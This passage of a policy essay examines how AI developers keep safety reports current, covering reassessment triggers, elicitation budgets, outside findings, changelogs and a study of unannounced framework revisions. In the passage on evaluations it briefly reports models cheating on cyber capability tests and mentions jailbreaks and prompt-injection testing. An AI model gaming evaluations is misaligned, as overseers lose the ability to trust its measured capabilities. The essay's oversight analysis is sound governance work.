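Missing an important change can be far worse, because customers and regulators keep relying on a conclusion that is no longer true. A graduated rule therefore seems sensible. A log entry takes minutes, so a company can write one for every change to the weights or the surrounding system. Automated tests take Larch's engineers a day, so the company can run them whenever it changes the weights, tools, thinking time or safeguards. It can reserve the full assessment for changes that look important in those tests or meet a condition listed in the report. An addendum would suit a change that alters some of the report's findings but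 not its main conclusion.

Even a graduated rule can miss changes that build up slowly. For example, a company might have to reassess a model only when a single update raises its score on a test of dangerous skills by more than 5%. Six updates that each raise the score by 4% would not require a reassessment, although together they raise it by about 27%.

A company should compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment. In this example, the second update would then trigger a reassessment, because the score would be just over 8% above the baseline. The company would need to keep the assessed version available, or at least its scores and the exact test settings. For the actual changes to Larch, the September version should be compared with the snapshots and filter described in the May report, not with the model customers were using in August.

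## New evidence about an unchanged model

A report can also go out of date when the model hasn't changed. If Larch had stayed the same all summer, the outside researcher's discovery of a better prompt in August would have shown that the company had underestimated how dangerous the model already was in May.

Such discoveries can come from better prompts, new tools or more computing power for each task. People who download a model can also train it further, which may undo its safeguards. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard but might not survive further training. Someone may also find a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. In February of that year the institute introduced an automated technique for producing jailbreaks that work on many different requests, even against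 the best-defended systems.

Tests of dangerous skills tend to understate what a model can do, because a better method may draw out more, while tests of safeguards tend to overstate the protection, because attackers can try things the company didn't. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests. The company also reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, according to its system card. Neither check can show how Astra will respond to jailbreaks that haven't been invented yet.

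### What a larger budget uncovers

In a 2023 paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed ways of improving a finished model. They estimated that most of these techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would.

Recent work focuses on how long testers let a model run. They usually set the limit in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* describes tests at a range of limits and gives some results as a "time horizon". This is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

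| Cyber time horizon | At 2.5 million tokens per task | At 50 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Estimate for the current frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

Someone who read only the smaller figure for current frontier models would think they could manage a morning's work, when they could manage nearly two days' work. The institute concludes that a score still rising when testing stops is a lower bound.

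Attackers can easily afford the larger budget. In the AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testers pay far more in total because they run many tasks several times each.

Success rates in those tests rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. The institute illustrates the danger with a hypothetical model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At the same rate, a model scoring 40% would reach a danger line of 60% with about 13 times the budget. The institute and the security company Irregular found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

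Extra computing doesn't help with every task. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, every model the institute tested stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, so a result on hacking may not carry over to advice on biology. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues warn in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that a low score at a single restrictive budget may reflect the test setup rather than the model. METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is enough where extra spending hardly changes it, but where returns are high, the measure must take spending into account. A developer could do this by publishing the whole curve of score against spending, or at least the budget at which testing stopped and whether the score was still rising.

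Testers can also miss an ability by chance. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The AI Security Institute reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts. At that rate, a tester who stopped after three attempts would see only failures about a third of the time.

Some scores are too high because the model cheated. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score is therefore a lower bound on a model's capability only if the testers have checked how the model got its answers.

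### One model on two setups

A better method can matter as much as a larger budget. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a model must work out by playing. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the written notes it chooses to keep. A second setup, adapted to the developer's software, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories.

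ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best scores as 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. The higher score cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so a rule triggered only by larger budgets would have missed it. GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100% on the adapted setup, according to ARC Prize's results page. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, a figure Mowshowitz quoted from ARC Prize in November 2026.

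The gap was wider for an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup, but The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that, with OpenAI's own settings, the model beat Claude Opus 5, which had scored about 30%. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup makes comparisons between companies fair. It now publishes both results for Astra, clearly labelled.

The standard setup is better for comparing developers' models under equal conditions, but the higher score matters more for a safety report, because someone planning an attack will use whatever works. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure a dangerous skill, so a 37-point jump on its games doesn't imply an equal jump in hacking ability.

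### Evidence that confirms a rating

New evidence can also support what a company has already published. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk before release. According to OpenAI, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal.

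SecurityWeek reported that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra had chained several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control of it. The outside evidence was more mixed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 39% of hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" tier.

On 1 December, about three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, a harder test that simulates a company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest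 run at 5 hours 18 minutes, with an estimated computing cost of $50.

For the test, the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is strong evidence of the models' skill, but it shows little about what a customer could do with the public version.

The result gives readers who distrusted OpenAI's own tests independent evidence, although the company could argue that it has nothing to amend because "Critical" is already its highest level. The result also has practical consequences. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

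Confirming evidence therefore belongs in an addendum if it makes an important conclusion much more certain, as this evidence does. A dated line is enough for weaker evidence. Companies should apply the same standard to results that contradict their reports, or they will be tempted to add only the flattering ones. If they add only results that change a conclusion, readers of a report with no additions can't tell whether later tests supported its conclusions or nobody ran any.

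### Stating what would overturn the report

Measure 7.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company to state in advance, in its Model Report, the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the risks would no longer hold.

A condition such as "if new evidence shows a higher risk" adds almost nothing. Larch's company could instead write that its conclusion on cyberattack no longer holds if anyone gets the model to score above 60% on a named test, using any method that costs less than $1,000 per attempt. This condition covers outsiders' results, and because it specifies the test, score and budget in advance, the company can't quietly change them after seeing a result.

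The company should also allow for results it hasn't seen yet. The Code's safety margin must account for weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. If later testing had typically raised the company's published scores by 15 points, the company should treat a new score of 40% as about 55%. Few readers could make that correction themselves, because they would need the company's old scores and the scores later testers achieved.

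The company sends these conditions to the European AI Office, but the Code does not specifically require it to include them in its public summary. A researcher could therefore get Larch to 65% without knowing that this result overturns the company's argument. Publishing the conditions would fix that, and most of them would reveal little to an attacker.

### Scheduled retests and dynamic safety cases

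A condition is useful only if somebody checks whether it has been met. The Code's six-month renewal doesn't ensure this for unchanged models, which are exempt. For Larch in August, the company could argue that the model had always had the ability and that only the measurement was new. Better evaluation methods are a separate reason for an update, but only once the company has reasonable grounds to believe that they undermine its case, and it may not have such grounds if it hasn't tried them.

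A schedule for retesting unchanged models would close this gap. Every few months, Larch's company could repeat its most important tests with the best available methods and a larger budget. It could also retest when the price of computing halves, since an attacker could then afford twice as many tokens.

Another approach builds on the safety case, which the AI Security Institute defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partly automated system for keeping the argument up to date. The company attaches measurable indicators to individual claims, and a change in an indicator can prompt a review of the claims that depend on it. The idea comes partly from work on the safety of self-driving cars.

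For Larch, the indicators for the claim "the model cannot plan a network attack alone" might be the highest score anyone has reached on the test and the price of a long run. The indicator for the claim "the filter stops almost all dangerous requests" might be the number of working jailbreaks that users report each month. If that number jumped, the company would review the filter and every conclusion that relied on it, but could leave the rest of the report unchanged.

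The company can only monitor what it thought to measure, so a new kind of attack might not affect any of the indicators. A dashboard that updates every day could also make an old argument look more current than it is. The company therefore still needs scheduled tests that include open-ended exploration.

### A channel for outsiders' findings

Outsiders will make some of these discoveries first. The Code lists anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws) among the ways a company might monitor a released model. It also requires the company to give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

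The Code also protects these evaluators from legal or technical retaliation if they follow certain rules, including the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. But the Code sets no deadline for a reply, so a company could ignore a researcher for six weeks and then learn from news coverage that its report was wrong.

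A better procedure would set deadlines. For example, the company would confirm receipt within five business days, say within 20 whether it had reproduced the result and which conclusions were affected, and by day 30 either amend the report or publish its reasons for leaving it unchanged.

Security researchers have used similar procedures for software flaws for decades. The procedures need some changes for AI models, which the AI Security Institute explored with the National Cyber Security Centre in 2025. A software company can often fix a flaw with a patch, but an AI developer can't easily remove a skill from a model. The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so the first company to hear of it should warn the others before the researcher publishes.

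### A score that rises from 40% to 65%

Suppose Larch scored 40% on the cyberattack test in March. The company had set its danger line at 60% and concluded in the May report that the model was not skilled enough to pose a severe risk. On Monday 3 August 2026, an outside researcher tells the company that the same snapshot scores 65% with a new method.

The company should first check the result, using the researcher's exact setup. According to the AI Security Institute, participants in a joint exercise by several countries' AI institutes recalled that small changes in method can greatly affect test results. The company should also read the transcripts for signs of cheating. If the test has 100 tasks, a score of 65% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the true figure could be below 60%. With 400 tasks, the margin is less than five points, so the whole range is above 60%.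 Even if the test has only 100 tasks, the company can no longer say with confidence that Larch is below 60%, which was the basis of its conclusion.

Several groups then need to know, though not all of them need the details.

| Who | What they need | When |
|---|---|---|
| The company's safety and security staff | The full method | 3 August |
| The European AI Office | An early warning, then the updated Model Report | The warning once the company reproduces the result; the update within five business days of its confirmation |
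| Other developers whose models may be affected | The method, in confidence | Once the company reproduces the result |
| Customers and the public | The new score, the conclusion it affects and any new restrictions | Once temporary protections are in place, and normally by 14 September |

The Code requires the updated Model Report, and 14 September is 30 business days after the company heard from the researcher. The early warning and the notices to customers and other developers are suggestions. SB 53 would not require a new transparency report, because the company hasn't deployed a new or substantially modified model. It might require one if the company rebuilt the filter in response.

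The March score can stay in the report as an accurate record of what one method achieved, but the company has to amend the conclusion it drew from it. In May the company argued that Larch lacked the skill, and it now has to argue that the safeguards will stop people from using that skill. It may have tested the safeguards only lightly because little depended on them then. The Code calls for safeguard tests whose depth matches how much the company relies on the safeguards, so the filter now needs much more thorough testing. If the company can't make the new argument, it must add protections and restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

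Related models may need new tests too. Suppose the company also sells Larch Mini, a cheaper version that scored 30%. The same 25-point gain would put it at 55%, just below the line, but its actual gain might be larger or smaller. The AI Security Institute found that newer models benefit more from extra computing but do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks. The company should therefore run the new method on every model whose report relies on the same test, starting with those closest to the line.

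If Larch had been Mini's reference model under the Code and lost that status, the company would have up to six months to respond. A first round of automated tests could take only days, so the company has little reason to wait that long to find out whether Mini has crossed the threshold.

### Limits on the duty

Companies need stopping rules for this duty, because testers can always try another prompt or spend more money. Some rules already exist. The institute is working on "minimum informative budgets", which testers would set by checking whether more computing still lets a model solve harder tasks. It has also released a tool that stops a test once its estimate is precise or stable enough. Companies can use small tests to decide where to look. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* reports that 20 runs limited to 1 million tokens each could distinguish successive generations of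 models, though it also found that new models unlock tasks that are hard to predict.

A company could also disregard methods that the attackers it is worried about couldn't afford. The Code requires elicitation at least as good as those attackers could manage, so a method that cost $10 million per attempt would matter for a hostile government but not for a lone criminal. Under the Code, monitoring ends when the company retires the model from the market. This cutoff works less well for downloadable models, because people can keep improving their copies after that.

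A more serious worry is that companies will test less. If a bad result means an embarrassing amendment and perhaps a withdrawn product, managers may prefer not to test. A duty to update that depends only on what the company knows makes this worse, because the company can avoid the duty by not finding out. Scheduled tests and access for outsiders reduce the problem, since a company can't then avoid bad results by limiting its own testing. Regulators could also treat updates made promptly as they treat incident reports, which the Code says are not an admission of wrongdoing. If a company published its testing budget and the range of results it thought likely at higher budgets, it would be less embarrassed when somebody got a result at the top of that range.

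Publishing new evidence can also help attackers. A working jailbreak is dangerous in itself, and criminals can learn from a score of 65% alone that the effort may be worthwhile. The public rarely needs the prompt, so the company can publish the new score, the approximate cost and the conclusion that the score affects, and give the full method only to the AI Office and trusted evaluators. If the method is to let the model run longer, attackers will probably think of it themselves, and secrecy mostly keeps customers from protecting themselves. If it is a specific way past a filter, the company can reasonably delay publication for a short time while it repairs the filter.

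## Addenda and changelogs

Once a company has changed a model or learned something new about it, it has to tell the people who rely on the old report. A short notice is enough for most changes, but a line such as "updated our biology safeguards" is nearly useless, because it could describe either a stronger filter or a weaker one. When Larch's company loosened its biology filter on 14 July, it could have published a notice like this:

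| What readers need to know | Larch's notice |
|---|---|
| Which report and model | Amends the safety report of 5 May; applies to Larch-d |
| What changed | The filter now allows general questions about viruses and toxins |
| In which direction | Protection is weaker: in tests, the filter missed 2% of dangerous requests, up from 1% |
| Why | The old filter blocked many harmless questions from students and doctors |
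| When | The change took effect on 14 July, the day of this notice |
| Whether the risk conclusion still holds | Yes, according to tests of the new filter that ended on 10 July |

A plain "yes" in the last row would be much less helpful, because readers couldn't tell whether the company had retested the filter or only assumed that the change was too small to matter. If the company hasn't finished checking, it should say so and give a date for the answer.

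The notice also has to reach people who saved the report in May, so the company should email it to its business customers as well as post it online.

### Four kinds of notice

An addendum lets a company explain one change in detail, with test results from before and after. Readers can compare it with the original report. But after eight addenda, readers have to piece together the model's current state from nine documents.

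An itemised changelog is quicker to scan and shows the order of events. But because each entry is short, the company can easily leave out the direction of a change or the evidence that it was safe.

A redline is a marked-up copy that shows every insertion and deletion. Software can produce one automatically, so nobody has to remember what changed. However, a redline marks a corrected comma the same way as a deleted promise, and it doesn't include the reasons for changes. It also covers only the text, so if the company had loosened Larch's filter without changing the report, a redline would not have shown it.

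A company can best explain why it made a large revision in a narrative announcement, usually a blog post. Readers can't rely on the announcement to learn exactly what changed, though, because the writer chooses a few themes and may leave out the rest.

A company can combine an addendum and a changelog. For the July change, it could publish an addendum with the new test results and link to it from a one-line changelog entry.

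### What Europe and California require

Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires an updated Model Report to contain a changelog "describing how and why" the company updated it, with a version number and the date of the change. Measure 1.3 has the same rule for frameworks. The updated Model Report must also describe the versions on the market and justify accepting the model's risks, so the AI Office should get most of the information in Larch's table. It may still have to work out the direction of a change for itself, because a company could arguably meet the "how and why" requirement by writing "We revised the biology filter in response to user feedback", without saying whether the filter became stricter or looser.

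Even when a company has to publish a summary of its Model Report, the Code does not specifically require the summary to include the changelog, so the public may not see any of it.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain material changes to their frameworks, but it has no equivalent rule for transparency reports. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that deploys a substantially modified model must publish a new report, but it does not have to explain how that report differs from the previous one. The law also does not require a company to give notice when it edits an existing report.

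SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Knowingly replacing a true finding with a false one would probably break that rule, but quietly deleting a true, unflattering finding might not. The law is stricter about redactions, which a company must describe and justify as far as it safely can.

### How developers announce changes

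OpenAI now dates at least some of the changes to its system cards. In the introduction to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI notes that it updated the card on 24 April to add information about safeguards for the model in the API. The note does not identify the new passages.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), first published on 9 July, has a change log and labels one passage "Added August 3, 2026". This makes the new text easier to find for someone who read the card in July. The passage is about prompt injection (hidden instructions that try to hijack a model) and describes how OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 models against GPT-Red, an AI model it trained to find new attacks.

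OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* on sensitive conversations covers an update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and it reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. The addendum compares safety results for the 15 August version of the model with those for the version launched on 3 October, so readers can see whether the results improved or worsened.

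Outsiders can also find changes by comparing saved copies of a page. *OpenAI GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is a record from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks edits to companies' documents. On 11 August the site detected a change to one sentence of the card. OpenAI had only replaced a link in the "Keep reading" section with one to a newer article, and the site rated the change "low" in severity. Automatic comparison can catch edits that a company never announces, but someone still has to pick out the important ones.

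OpenAI uses the word "addendum" for different kinds of documents, which can be confusing. A list of titles that ConductAtlas saved includes an "addendum" about sensitive conversations and another, to the GPT-5.2 card, that introduces a separate model, GPT-5.2-Codex. The GPT-5.2 card is called an "update" to the GPT-5 card. A customer who uses GPT-5.2 can't tell from the word "addendum" alone whether her model has changed or OpenAI has released another one.

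Anthropic publishes addenda too. *Blueprints of Trust* mentions some that cover new reasoning and coding abilities and their hazards. Anthropic also revises published cards, as it did with Fable 5's in June.

Changelogs for the models themselves are common but often incomplete. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of nine developers kept public release notes or a changelog. Only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) described changes in how existing models behaved, and only two flagged changes relevant to safety, such as changes in what a model refuses. Of the seven developers with a consumer chatbot, only Mistral included the chatbot's model updates in its changelog for developers.

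Two of the nine offered a machine-readable changelog, which a business could use to set up automatic alerts for changes to a supplier's model. The business would still need the safety report or an addendum to learn whether a change affected the developer's conclusions about risk.

### A version history with hazard records

*Blueprints of Trust* includes a sample version history for an invented medical chatbot. Users discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The company records the problem as ASH-2025-0142, the 142nd "AI Safety Hazard" listed in 2025. It then strengthens the chatbot's guardrail, adds an instruction to the system prompt and publishes version 1.3 of the system card.

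| Version | Date | Type of change | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 23 July 2025 | Minor (safety enhancement) | Stronger guardrails against the wellness trick; linked to ASH-2025-0142 |
| 1.2 | 15 June 2025 | Minor (performance tuning) | Faster answers; no safety components affected |
| 1.0 | 1 February 2025 | Major (initial release) | First public version |

The hazard number is the most useful part, because a hospital that had heard about ASH-2025-0142 could search for it and find the version with the fix. The entry for 1.3 also lists the parts of the card that the company rewrote, so a returning reader knows where to look. The 1.2 entry is useful too, because in it the company states that it did not change any safety components.

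The sample also shows that a tidy history can omit important information. It skips from 1.0 to 1.2, so readers can't tell whether version 1.1 existed. The link to the incident report is internal, and the entry has no test results for the new guardrail. Because the entry is labeled "minor", a customer whose software ignores minor changes would not learn that the chatbot had been giving dangerous medical advice. Separate labels for the size of a change and its effect on safety would prevent this.

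*Blueprints of Trust* proposes that each company assign its own hazard numbers until a central body exists to do so, and it concedes that this could lead to overlapping numbers and confusion. To keep the work manageable, it also proposes that software generate the card whenever the company builds a new version of the system. Software can easily record a new model version or filter setting, but people would still have to decide whether the risk conclusion still holds.

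### How much companies leave out

A company could publish a notice for every revision and still omit most of what it changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often this happens with safety frameworks. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, along with the companies' own accounts of their revisions. Seven of the developers had published more than one labelled version. Zhu took twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these seven and traced 710 commitments, including some that appeared only in the newer version.

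A commitment is a statement in which the company undertakes to do something, whether the wording is "must" or only "may". Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who was responsible, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result.

Zhu then asked what a person would learn about each material change from the company's account alone. The company had announced a change if the reader would know what had changed and in which direction. It had partly announced a change if it named the commitment, or the group of commitments it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance. If the account didn't mention even the group, the change was silent. The "silent revision rate" comes in two forms:

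- Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Suppose a company makes ten material changes. It announces three, partly announces four and makes three silently. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as silent, so it is (3 + 4) ÷ 10, or 70%. The lenient rate counts only the fully silent changes, so it is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. The 40-percentage-point difference is the share of changes that the company partly announced.

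Four of the twelve pairs came from xAI, which had published no account of its revisions. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes. Companies did not identify 64% of these changes (the strict rate; 95% confidence interval 59–69%), and for 30% they did not even point to the right area (the lenient rate). For about a third of the changes, the company pointed to the right area but left readers to find the change themselves.

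| Framework revision | Words in the company's account | Separate items listed | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,710 | 11 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 3 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 1,971 | 12 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 863 | 3 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 6 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
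| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 1,353 | 7 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to February 2026 | 291 | 6 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 2,139 | 3 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and did worse than Google DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1. Accounts with more items tended to have lower strict rates, and length mattered less. Eight revisions are too few to be sure of either pattern. Narrative accounts had a strict rate of 70% and itemised ones 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

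A company can mention a change without explaining it. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. When it changed this to at least every twelve, it wrote in its changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence". Google DeepMind removed "2x" and the baseline years 2020–2024 from a threshold for AI-accelerated research, and described the thresholds in its announcement as "sharpened". Meta was much clearer about a more serious change, writing that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

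Redlines did better, partly because Zhu gives every redlined revision a rate of zero, since a redline shows all changes to the text. As a check, Zhu traced Anthropic's revision from 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. The changelog and version history alone would have left two of the five unannounced or only partly announced. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions of its policy, but not for the largest, from 2.2 to 3.0.

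### Which changes go unannounced

Of the 306 material changes to the frameworks' existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a non-binding section. The share falls to about 48% if the 173 commitments that companies added are included. Zhu counted a change as a weakening even if it also strengthened the commitment in another way. Without these mixed cases, the 75% becomes 70%.

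On the strict measure, companies failed to fully announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The rate was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight pairs. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies therefore mentioned the subject of a weakening about as often as that of a strengthening, but were less likely to make clear what had changed.

This may not be deliberate. The people who write a changelog may be proudest of what they added, and Zhu draws no conclusion about motives. Either way, readers who rely on companies' accounts will think the frameworks have held up better than they have.

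One weakness of the study is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disagreements, while Claude, an AI system, assisted with the first round and further runs of Claude models checked the results. Agreement was also low when two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu on whether companies had announced changes fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, mostly because they disagreed about whether a company had announced a change or only partly announced it.

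Despite this, the strict rate was fairly stable. On the sample, it was 52% and 55% using the two models' codes, and 58% using Zhu's. The lenient rate is much less stable. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and moved many from "silent" to "partly announced".

The result also depends on how finely one divides the text. If a whole section counts as announced whenever the company announced any change in it, the strict rate falls to 49%. There is no comparison with other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusual.

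Most importantly for safety reports, Zhu deliberately left out system cards. Companies might describe changes to a card more carefully than changes to a framework, because an amendment often concerns a single test or safeguard, or less carefully, because SB 53 requires a justification for changes to a framework but not to a transparency report. Nobody has yet measured which is true.

### A duty to list every change

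Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. The existing duty to justify changes does not achieve this, because a company can explain the general aim of a revision without listing each change. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but there is no sign that it made companies' accounts more complete.

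Listing the material changes to a framework would take fairly little time. The eight revisions averaged 49 such changes each, so at 15 minutes to write and check each entry, a list would take about 12 hours. Even Anthropic's 86 changes would take less than three working days, which is little compared with the work of rewriting the policy.

For a safety report, the company would list changes to findings, safeguards and conclusions instead of commitments. The duty should apply only to new editions of the same report. If it also covered a report on a new model, the company would have to list hundreds of differences between the two models, most of which already appear in the comparison tables in system cards.

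A stronger objection is that companies would have to write "we weakened this safeguard" in their own words. Some might respond by making vaguer promises, which rarely need amending. Others might put off a sensible change to avoid bad press. A company could also leave an awkward change off the list by deciding it wasn't material. The disagreements in Zhu's own study suggest that honest readers would sometimes differ about whether an entry was clear enough.

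Some of these problems would go away if companies could publish a redline instead, which takes almost no work to produce and doesn't require them to admit fault. Zhu argues that a redline would automatically satisfy the proposed duty. That seems too generous, because the duty includes stating the direction of each change, and Zhu reports that Anthropic's materials for version 3.1, including the redline, gave no direction for two of the five changes. That redline had only 15 marked passages, six of them editorial. A redline of a 200-page system card could have hundreds, and if the company had reorganised the document, almost every page might be marked.

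Companies should publish both a redline and a list of material changes. The redline makes it hard to hide a change to the text, and the list shows readers which changes matter and whether they increase the risk. An auditor could check a random sample of the redlined passages against the list. If a deleted safeguard appeared in the redline but not in the list, the company would have to explain why it considered the deletion immaterial.

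## Living documents and frozen editions

A company that has published several addenda also has to decide whether to keep the original report at one address and revise it in place, as a living document, or to leave each dated version unchanged after publication, as a frozen edition.

A hospital considering buying Larch in October needs a living document, because it wants to know how risky the model is now. An investigator judging whether the company was right to release Larch in May has to go by what the company knew then, so she needs a frozen edition.

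Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, argued that the risk of the company's models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR wrote in May that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion anyway, partly because its own later tests suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do such research. If Anthropic had added that evidence to the February text, future readers would have thought its original case was stronger than it was.

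### From model cards to web pages

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model and include fields for its date and version. Developers adopted the format widely but filled it in unevenly, according to a study of 32,111 cards that Zhu cites. In 2022 Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed "Reward Reports", living documents for systems that keep changing in use. Developers would use them to record each change to what the system was optimising for and to the assumptions behind it.

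Frontier developers now follow the idea in part. Anthropic calls its safety framework a "living document" and promises to log every change on a web page and in the framework itself. The page links to every version since September 2023, several with redlines. But in the framework, Anthropic promises only to keep the current version on its website. It does promise to keep past editions of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals, available at one link.

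Practice varies more for reports on models. OpenAI revises some of its web-based system cards in place, recording the changes in a dated note for GPT-5.5 and a change log for GPT-5.6. Anthropic publishes its risk reports as a series, and in each report it must discuss noteworthy changes to its safeguards since the previous one.

### New text under an old name

Revising a document in place causes trouble when a company changes the text but keeps the same identifier. Zhu found nine safety framework files that companies had replaced at the same address or under the same version label, without a new identifier. Most of the changes were trivial. For example, Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and OpenAI tidied its punctuation.

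Meta changed the commitments in its framework without changing the version number. Version 1.1 originally covered models that would match or exceed the most advanced ones. In a later file, also labelled 1.1, Meta deleted "match or", so the framework no longer covered a model that only equalled the frontier. Meta also changed the trigger for withholding a model from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario". A citation to version 1.1 could therefore refer to either set of commitments.

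The importance of some of the other edits is debatable. xAI removed "AISI", the usual abbreviation for a government AI safety or security institute, from a list of organisations that had helped it choose topics for its biological weapons filter. Zhu classed the edit as immaterial, but a reader who wanted to know whether a government body was involved might disagree.

A company can also keep its changelog but remove the versions it describes. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy SB 53, has a changelog covering four versions from December 2025 to July 2026. When Zhu collected the files, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the portal that hosts the framework. According to the 2 March entry, the company revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Without the December text,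 nobody outside the company can tell whether those tiers are now easier or harder for a model to reach. SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow its framework, so anyone checking whether it did so in April 2026 would need the version in force that month.

Overwriting a safety report would also make outside criticism hard to follow. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and one it received on 3 March. It did much the same for the February risk report. In both cases METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text along the lines of the later version, and it directed readers to its review of the original. One of its criticisms was that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". If Anthropic corrected the count and kept no copy of the original, readers of METR's review could not find the mistake in the report.

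A report may also have a private version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions that, for an earlier review, the evaluators had read five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public report. Reviewers therefore need to state the date of the text they read and whether it was the public version.

Even a careful company can end up with two current texts. OpenAI (2026) put the introduction to the GPT-5.5 card, including the note about its April update, on its deployment safety site. The same introduction is on its main site, where the note has one extra comma. That difference is harmless, but a company that keeps a living document in two places has to remember to revise both.

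### Old numbers and scattered addenda

A reader who finds an old frozen edition may take it for the current view. In February Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August the company had raised the rating to "low". An insurer who found the February report through a search engine would get the old rating.

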